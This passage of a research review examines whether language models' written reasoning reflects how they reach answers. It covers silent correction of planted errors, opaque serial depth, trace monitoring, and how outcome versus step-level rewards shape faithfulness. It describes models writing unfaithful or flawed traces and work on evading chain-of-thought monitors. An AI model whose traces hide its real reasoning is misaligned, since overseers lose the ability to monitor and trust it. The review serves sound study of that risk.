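The gap was largest on the shortest chains (20.2 points) and fell to 6.6 points at six hops. Because the swaps worked about equally well at every length, the text edits must have become less effective, from at least 95% at two hops to around 85% at six. The narrowing gap therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3-4B relied more on its written steps in longer chains.

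### What a failed edit says about silent correction

When a model silently corrects an edit to its written reasoning, its answer stays the same. In these lookups, this could have happened for at most 12% of the edits to Qwen3-4B's traces, and some of those runs may instead have reached a third answer or corrected the name in writing.

An edit can fail for two reasons. In the apples problem (12 crates of 8 apples, 30 sold), suppose the model writes "12 × 8 = 86" and answers 66. The network may have recalculated the product from the question without using the 86. Or it may have used the hidden states at "86", which could contain the correct 96 even though the written number is wrong.

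Swapping hidden states between two runs could help separate these explanations. The researchers would need a second run with 13 crates in which the model also writes 86 for the product but gives the right answer, 74. They would then copy the hidden states at "86" from that run into the original one. The digits are the same in both, so only the unwritten information would change. If the answer changed from 66 to 74, the hidden states at the wrong number must have carried the right product. If it stayed at 66, the network probably got the product from somewhere else, though it might have used the original states below the swapped layer.

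Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane didn't run this test. Their swaps replace one correct step with a step that would be correct in another problem, and they didn't look separately at runs with a wrong trace and a right answer.

### When the trace seems not to matter

*Bypassing the Rationale* uses patching to measure how much an answer depends on the trace as a whole. The experiment replaces the hidden states at the trace tokens with states from a run without a trace, then measures how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. It repeats this at random positions outside the trace as a control. Leaving aside adjustments for very small drops, the score at each layer is

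$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching random positions lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means patching the trace had no more effect than patching random positions.

On general-knowledge yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the average across layers ranged from 0.00 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for a Phi model. Yet Qwen3-4B's steps were load-bearing in 76.9% of the lookup swaps. The tasks probably account for much of the difference, because a model may have learned the answer to a general-knowledge question in training but has no such source for facts about Tovar.

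The study is also a weak test of whether models use their own reasoning. The traces came from the datasets, not from the models, and the prompts already contained the reference answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the "trace" was only the instruction to think step by step, so scores near zero are unsurprising. Each task had only 10 or 20 examples. The paper doesn't explain how token positions were matched when the prompt without a trace was much shorter.

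The paper acknowledges that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the trace. Lower layers may have already copied information from the trace to other tokens, leaving nothing for a later patch to remove. On 20 grade-school problems, scores for DialoGPT-large, an old dialogue model, ranged from 0 to 0.87. Five were exactly 0, which could mean either that the model didn't use the trace or that it had already copied the relevant information.

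Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when the answer becomes readable inside the network. They tested nine open models on seven benchmarks and used the logit lens at every step to estimate the probability of the correct answer. They counted a probability above 0.3 as a commitment, then checked whether the trace had already stated that answer. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps.

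In 58.0% of the recorded mismatches, the probability barely changed from one step to the next. The team calls these "confabulated steps" and concludes that models often keep writing after they have committed to an answer. But the definition would also cover a probability that stays low after the trace has stated the answer. About 85% of these steps came from solutions in which the model had not committed to an answer at least two steps before the text stated it, so the label covers much more than early commitment.

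Li and colleagues classify 5.2% of the mismatches as "silent error correction", but they use the term differently from the studies of faulty traces. Their category requires only that the two signals disagree for a stretch and then agree, with no open revision in the text. A flawless solution to the apples problem could qualify if the network favoured 66 while the trace was still calculating 12 × 8. This category always overlapped with others, so the team couldn't test its causal role.

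The paper's other interventions are more informative. The team replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from another problem, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The confabulated steps therefore mattered less, but most other single steps didn't matter much either. The model still had the question and the rest of the trace.

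The team also removed the direction associated with the answer word from the hidden states. In one setting, this changed whether the answer was right on 11 of 20 problems. However, some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word, so the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to write the word at all.

One of the examples pairs a faulty derivation with a correct internal signal. On a multiple-choice physics question, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps. Its written calculation reached 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58 m/s, and it then wrote that its result matched none of the options. This would be a good case for activation patching, but the team only observed it.

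### When the model ignores a wrong step

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited text rather than activations, but their experiments come closer to silent correction. They had models write a structured intermediate result, such as a marking checklist or a record of a program's variables, before the final answer. A fixed rule determined the answer from this result, so every edit implied one particular answer. If the researchers introduce an error into a correct variable record and the model still gives the program's true output, the model has answered correctly despite the faulty trace.

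They tested 12 models on four tasks. The effect was clearest when the models had to predict the output of short Python functions:

| Model | Answer matches its own trace | Answer matches the altered trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% |

The largest Qwen model was the most consistent with its own traces and the least likely to follow an altered one. It still had the function and its input, and was probably good enough at code to recalculate the output. But the score counts any answer other than the predicted one as a failure, so it doesn't show how many of the other answers were correct. Some alterations also corrected wrong traces instead of introducing errors.

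Models generally followed planted errors more often than corrections, but the two groups of problems differ. The team corrected only traces that the model had got wrong, which probably came from harder problems, so the comparison doesn't establish that models are easier to mislead than to help.

Asking the models to trust the altered trace made little difference. Qwen3 8B's combined score, which requires the answer to match both the original and the altered trace, stayed at 30% on the Python task even when the prompt called the trace "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". When the team let models pass the trace to an external tool that calculated the answer, the gap between the two kinds of consistency almost disappeared. But the models only had to copy the trace into the tool, so this doesn't show that they would rely on it in their own calculations.

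Among these studies, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, intervened most directly on hidden states after a model had ignored an error. They first scored each step's effect on the answer by slightly changing the numbers in the step and measuring how much the probability of the original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. On MATH competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B.

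A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless when the model wrote it. If a later line repeats a result, the network can still reach the answer when one of the two copies is missing. The team also altered only the numbers in a step, so the step still showed the plan. But removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, which is better evidence that many of them were redundant.

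Next, the team made a steering vector from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They selected cases where the model had to answer without writing more steps and was right despite a planted error. Adding the vector to the hidden states of the faulty step made 14.0% to 59.5% of these answers wrong, depending on the model and problem set. Random vectors did so in 1.5% to 21.5% of cases. Both ranges come from whichever layer worked best.

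This is good evidence that hidden states influence whether the model uses a wrong step. But the model could already give the right answer from the steps before the error, so it did not have to repair anything. Zhao and colleagues also counted any wrong answer as a success. In the apples problem, a change from 66 to 56 would suggest that the model had started using the written 86, while a change to 41 might only mean that the vector had disrupted the calculation.

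None of these five studies used activation patching to find the source of a correct answer after a wrong reasoning trace. Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they steered the model after a planted error and had no donor run from which to predict a particular new answer.

### How much fits between two tokens

Some limits on silent correction follow from a model's architecture and can be established without examining any particular trace. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, an ordinary language model has to write something down and continue in a later pass.

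*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this idea into a measure. It breaks the network's computation into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. A chain ends when it reaches something people can read, such as a written token.

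Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. For example, a network can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding four pairs, then two pairs, then the final pair. The measure also uses the shallowest reasonable way to compute the same result, so a wasteful design doesn't inflate the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the team calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

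Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different elementary operations and give an approximate formula for a standard model:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of each hidden-state vector and S is the number of tokens in the text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, so with 4,096 tokens its depth is about 32 × (48 + 12 + 17) = 2,464. Making the text 32 times longer raises this only to 2,624. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens, it can run 10,000 passes in sequence, each using the tokens written before it.

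These figures are limits on what a network of a given shape could do, and trained models fall far short of them. An elementary operation is also much smaller than a step of reasoning, since even one layer requires dozens of such operations.

The benefits of writing a trace fit the argument. Li and colleagues tested five models on seven benchmarks and found an average accuracy of 68.6% with a trace and 27.0% without one. On ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories, accuracy rose from near zero to over 94%. That gap seems too large for capacity alone to explain, because ProsQA questions normally offer two options and guessing should give about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the models also failed to answer in the expected form.

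### Easy sums and long derivations

The capacity argument doesn't rule out silent correction on easy arithmetic. Calculating 12 × 8 and subtracting 30 takes only two dependent steps. The 12-layer models that Puduppully and colleagues trained without traces could solve most problems that required seven such steps. A current model has far more layers, so it can easily ignore an incorrect 86 in its written reasoning and recalculate the answer before writing its next token.

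Suppose a problem can't be solved in fewer than 200 sequential steps, and the model makes a mistake at step 20. If it carries the mistake through the remaining 180 lines but still gives the right answer, it can't have redone all 180 steps silently in the pass before the answer.

The model also could not have kept a correct version of the calculation going in its hidden states while it wrote the wrong one. Each new correct value would depend on an earlier one that was never written down, so the model would have to compute it in a later layer. With only a few dozen layers, it would run out long before the end of the 200 steps. The right answer would need another explanation, such as recall, a cancelling error or a shortcut that avoids most of the steps.

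The limit on unwritten computation applies to the amount of dependent calculation between written tokens, not the length of the whole solution, so a silent correction can be easy even in a hard problem. If the model makes a mistake at step 20 and uses the right value at step 21, it has to recalculate only one step internally and can then write the rest of the derivation correctly.

It is also hard to establish how much sequential calculation a problem needs. Computer scientists have good theoretical reasons to think that shallow computation can't solve some problems, including certain planning problems, but those reasons rest on unproved conjectures. The capacity argument also doesn't rule out a model guessing the answer to a competition problem without finding the proof.

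### Why the written tokens need not be valid steps

Even when a calculation has to pass through written tokens, those tokens only have to carry information from one forward pass to the next, and they don't have to form a valid argument. Each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, whether the equation it appears in is true or false.

In principle, a model could consistently write 86 to represent 96 and later read it as 96. A person would see a mistake, but the model would still recover the right value. More simply, when a written product is wrong, a later pass can recalculate it from numbers that the trace restates. In both cases, the trace is necessary even though one of its steps is false.

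Sheffield and colleagues' measure reflects this distinction. If training gradually garbles a model's text, the measured depth doesn't increase, because the model still passes information through tokens it learned from human writing. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate the depth before training, and they acknowledge that the text may become hard to understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise point out that a readable token shows part of a computation's state but is far from explaining the computation.

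The argument is still a reason to monitor traces. If a harmful plan takes long sequential reasoning, some of that reasoning has to pass through the text, where a person or another model may catch it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue separately that the text should be understandable, because models learn to write by imitating people and so should mostly use words in the usual way. They also cite 2025 stress tests by Emmons and colleagues, in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a trace. Silent correction of an easy sum doesn't contradict the argument, which applies only to reasoning too long for the model to do without writing.

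The limit depends on the network's design. Some experimental models feed their hidden states back into the network instead of writing tokens, and each round adds to the opaque depth. A thousand rounds in a network the size of Llama 3.1 8B would raise it from about 2,500 operations to about 2.5 million, enough in principle for a very long unwritten calculation. Among open models with a written trace, Sheffield and colleagues found none with an opaque depth above 17,000 operations, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. The traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. Greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

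## Training experiments with answer-only and step-by-step rewards

Most reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring solutions more likely. With an outcome reward, a solution scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the steps. With a step-level reward, the score also depends on the steps.

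Guo and colleagues blamed outcome rewards for the flawed solutions in their audit, but they had no comparable model trained differently. Training experiments can provide that comparison.

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several solutions to the same problem. If solution i earns reward Rᵢ, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

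$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In simplified form, the update to the model follows

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid q,\, y_{i,<t})$$

where G is the number of solutions, q is the question and π is the probability that the model gave to each token. The same Aᵢ multiplies every token in a solution, so a wrong line or a lucky jump gets as much credit as a sound step if the answer is right.

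Suppose the model writes four solutions to the apples problem (12 crates of 8, 30 sold). The mean and standard deviation of their rewards are both 0.5.

| Solution | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 30 = 66. | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × 8 = 86. The answer is 66. | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × 8 = 86. 86 − 30 = 56. | 0 | −1 |
| 12 × 8 = 86. 86 − 30 = 56. | 0 | −1 |

The two solutions that end in 66 earn the same reward. The false line "12 × 8 = 86" appears in one of them but also in both failures, so on balance the update makes it less likely. The update makes the jump from 86 to 66 more likely because it appears only in a success, and makes the correct subtraction 86 − 30 = 56 less likely because it appears only in failures. An outcome reward can therefore discourage a mistake while encouraging silent correction of it, though it would encourage an explicit correction just as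 much.

### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the averaging usually works in favour of sound reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the same chance for a flawed one. In a large group, the average advantages are

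$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α is greater than β, sound solutions gain on average and flawed ones lose. For example, with p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound solutions average about +1.0 and flawed ones about −0.4.

These averages include the flawed solutions that fail. In this example, every solution with the right answer has an advantage of +1.2, whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. Out of 100 solutions, 27 would reach the right answer through sound reasoning and 14 through flawed reasoning. If training multiplied the probability of every right solution by the same factor until no wrong answers remained, the share of sound solutions would rise from 30% to 66%. But 66% of the solutions with right answers were already sound before training, so the theorem doesn't show that a right answer becomes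 more trustworthy.

The team also tested the claim on real models. Earlier work had found that models without this training catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggested that training only makes existing reasoning paths more likely. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the extra successes were lucky. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K solutions has both a right answer and sound reasoning. If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, then

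$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome rewards scored clearly higher than its base model on this measure, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the result. The difference was much less apparent on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

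An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. The team ran it several times on each solution, compared lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But a solution also had to be complete to pass, so the trained model may lead partly because it writes out more of its working.

When the team repeated the training, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first training steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and it is the paper's best evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning. But the rise was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flaws.

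In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) also found fewer errors in reasoning traces after training a 0.5-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on grade-school problems. They used GPT-4o to check the traces for false premises, false rules and arithmetic errors. On problems the model could solve both before and after training, the share of traces without such errors rose to as much as 96%. On problems it solved only after training, the share rose from 0% to about 85%, but the starting figure was 0% by definition because the measure counts every trace with a wrong answer as incoherent. GPT-4o's labels were only 57.8% accurate on a set labelled by people.

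The comparison of thinking and ordinary models on Putnam problems is weaker evidence than it appears. In all three pairs, Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed fewer shortcuts in the thinking model. But the Claude pair is a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering with and without thinking, so it shows the effect of thinking at length and doesn't test different rewards. The two Qwen models differ in size. The DeepSeek pair is the fairest comparison, but its two models had only five confirmed shortcuts in total.

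### When flawed traces also succeed

Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO with an outcome reward to their small maze models, which produce search traces that a program can check. Each model became more accurate on the type of maze it was trained on, but on one of the two types the traces became much less valid. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

| Mazes and training steps | Right path | Valid traces among right paths | Right path and valid trace | Invalid traces with a right path |
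|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, 0 | 80% | 97% | 78% | 10% |
| No loops, 140 | 90% | 98% | 88% | 13% |
| Random walls, 0 | 56% | 81% | 46% | 20% |
| Random walls, 70 | 82% | 65% | 54% | 62% |
| Random walls, 140 | 89% | 43% | 39% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that a valid trace always comes with a right path. This should hold because the program rejects a trace that doesn't lead to the path in the answer. In Wen and colleagues' notation, α is then 1 and the last column is β.

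On mazes without loops, invalid traces rarely led to the goal, and training produced more valid ones. On mazes with random walls, valid traces became more common in the first 70 training steps, as the theorem predicts. Meanwhile, the share of invalid traces that reached the goal (β) rose during training from 20% to 82%, although Wen and colleagues expected it to fall. This rise weakened the incentive to write valid traces, and by step 140 they were rarer than at the start.

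The fall in valid traces between steps 70 and 140 goes against the theorem, since α was still greater than β. The theorem concerns average updates on the training problems and treats traces only as sound or flawed. A real update also changes how the model writes all other traces. Once errors in a trace barely lower the expected reward, little prevents them from accumulating.

The rise in β suggests that training taught the models to correct errors without writing the corrections down. Another possible explanation is that many of the errors may be harmless, since one illegal entry makes a whole trace invalid. But models can improve without producing valid traces. For the team's models trained on traces from unrelated mazes, GRPO raised accuracy from 83% to 99.5% on mazes without loops and from 89% to 98.5% on mazes with random walls, although none of their traces was valid.

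These results can be reconciled with Wen and colleagues' if the effect of an outcome reward depends on how often a flaw leads to a wrong answer. Training should remove arithmetic slips in word problems, since they usually make the answer wrong, but missing proofs in competition problems can survive because the answer is often right without them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly proves that training on outcomes finds the correct sequence of steps if correct steps are sufficiently more likely than wrong ones to lead to right answers. With a weak starting model, they may not be, and training can then settle on wrong steps.

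*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that, in models that work with images as well as text, outcome rewards raised average accuracy on five benchmarks but did not change the share of questions with both a right answer and consistent reasoning. Right answers that were inconsistent with the reasoning became much more common. A reward that ranked correct solutions to the same question by their reasoning raised the share with both a right answer and consistent reasoning to 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for the outcome reward.

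### Marking solutions with a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a mark out of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem. The rubrics had to accept any valid method but required solutions to check conditions, cover all cases and link each step to the next. The team left out problems where Gemini's answer differed from the reference answer.

Gemini then marked sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce Gemini's marks. This model supplied the reward when they trained another copy of Qwen on about 9,000 problems. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point, on the same problems and for the same number of steps, but with an outcome reward.

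| Result | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer that Gemini judged sound | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |
| Right answers with flaws, according to people | 152 of 403 (38%) | 153 of 457 (33%) |

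The top row is derived from the gaps the team reports between the two AIME measures. It shows that the rubric-trained model also answered many more problems correctly, so the rise from 26.7% to 62.6% reflects better problem-solving as well as cleaner solutions.

The human grades in the bottom row are less impressive than the team's headline results. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but the number of right answers with flawed working hardly changed. Their share of all right answers fell from 38% to 33%, which could easily be due to chance. These figures may understate the rubric's benefit, because the rubric-trained model probably solved harder problems, where flaws are more common, and more of its flaws may have been harmless.

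Gemini classified the flaws in the middle rows. The 71% fall in miracle steps excludes flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, because the team wanted to study errors that the rubric could address. But training a model on rubric marks does not discourage flaws that the rubric misses. In a separate test of the trained marker, 17.6% of the solutions with a full ten marks were flawed.

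The increase in harmless slips seems to come from longer solutions. In the reflection problem from the audit, the outcome-trained model undid two rounds instead of six and was right by coincidence. The rubric-trained model worked out a formula for one round, found that two rounds return every point to its starting position, and correctly concluded that six do too. While checking its answer round by round, it then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Both solutions count as flawed, but only the rubric-trained model's contains a valid derivation of the answer.

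The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging the steps. Gemini, a far stronger model than the one being trained, wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks that trained the reward model, and judged the final results, while the comparison model learned only from an answer key. A mark out of ten also distinguishes better failed attempts from worse ones, whereas an outcome reward gives them all 0.

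Mang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the stronger teacher, but say that having Gemini score every step without a rubric would have cost too much, at about 200 calls per problem. The team already had Gemini mark whole solutions with a rubric, so a cheaper control would be to have it give each whole solution a single mark without one.

### Choosing better examples in *PRO-Step*

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on a different task. Their model answers questions that require several facts, and it can search Wikipedia between steps. The model may still answer correctly after a wrong search, for example if it already knows the answer.

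The team sampled 31,728 attempts, and QwQ-32B labelled each step good or bad. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to write a short justification and then a label. For new questions, the researchers built trees of possible next steps and chose pairs of alternatives from the same point. Training then made the preferred step in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They ranked each step s by

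$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + 0.3\,\hat{r}(s)$$

where Q̄ summarises how well attempts passing through the step turned out, and r̂ is 1 if the step model called the step good and 0 if it called it bad.

The control used the same trees and training settings but ranked steps only by the quality of the final answers. Of its preferred examples, 19.8% were flawed but successful. Scoring the steps reduced this to 10.7%. After training with step scores, 26.8% of the model's right answers had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 40.3% for the control. The number of right answers also rose, from 447 to 474 out of 1,500.

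This isolates the effect of scoring steps better than the rubric experiment does, but QwQ-32B again both supplied the training labels and judged the results. In an audit, QwQ-32B's agreement with Claude Opus 4.7 was moderate on search steps (Cohen's kappa of 0.52) and barely above chance on reasoning steps (0.12). In addition, many "flawed" steps are not false statements, because steps count as bad by default, including ones that only repeat earlier reasoning or make a vague search.

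Factors other than the reward also matter. Search-R1, an earlier system trained with an outcome reward, used flawed reasoning in 33.3% of its correct answers, a lower rate than the control. ReasonRAG, which scores steps by the final answers they lead to, had the lowest rate at 21.6%, but it got fewer answers right, and its difference from *PRO-Step* could be due to chance.

### More faithful, or only more valid?

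A step-level reward of this kind depends on the text, so it can favour valid traces without making them faithful. A model that recalls 66 can earn full marks by writing a correct derivation that it didn't use. Penalising every visible mistake might even make traces less faithful, by training the model to leave out its false starts or correct them without comment. Kim and colleagues' rules, however, reward open recovery from a failed search by counting a new and different search as a good step.

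The gains in accuracy suggest that training changed more than the look of the derivations, since better-looking derivations alone wouldn't help Mang and colleagues' model find right answers to more AIME problems. But a model can get better at solving problems and still write traces that don't show how it solved them. Neither team planted errors in the trained models' traces or swapped the models' hidden states to test whether the answers depended on the steps.

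Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured that dependence more directly, although mainly for outcome rewards. They cut a trace off after each of its T tokens and made the model answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability of the model's original answer after k tokens, the causal importance of the trace is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

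where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model already gives 66 the same high probability before it writes "12 × 8", the score is near 0. The team also tested sufficiency, by checking whether another model gave the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

Across 40 tasks, training a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards lowered the causal importance of its reasoning traces in 19 tasks and their sufficiency in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended close to zero, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well. On a matrix task, for instance, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans. These results support the idea that outcome rewards shape the trace mainly when the model needs the trace.

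Adding rewards for causal importance and sufficiency raised both measures without reducing accuracy, as did a small amount of training on good traces beforehand. This is the most relevant evidence that training can make an answer depend more on its trace. But an answer can depend on its trace even if the trace is unfaithful or its steps are invalid. A model could score well on causal importance because it needs the extra tokens for computation that the words don't describe. The sufficiency test makes this less likely, but it is lenient, because the other model may fill in missing steps or give the same wrong answer both times.

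Training can also change what a model writes more than how it represents mistakes internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of outcome-reward training. The model's single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but the way its hidden states encoded a planted arithmetic error did not change. Probes did find a clear effect of training at the output token. The study covers one small model and one kind of error, and nobody has run the same test on a model trained with rubric marks.
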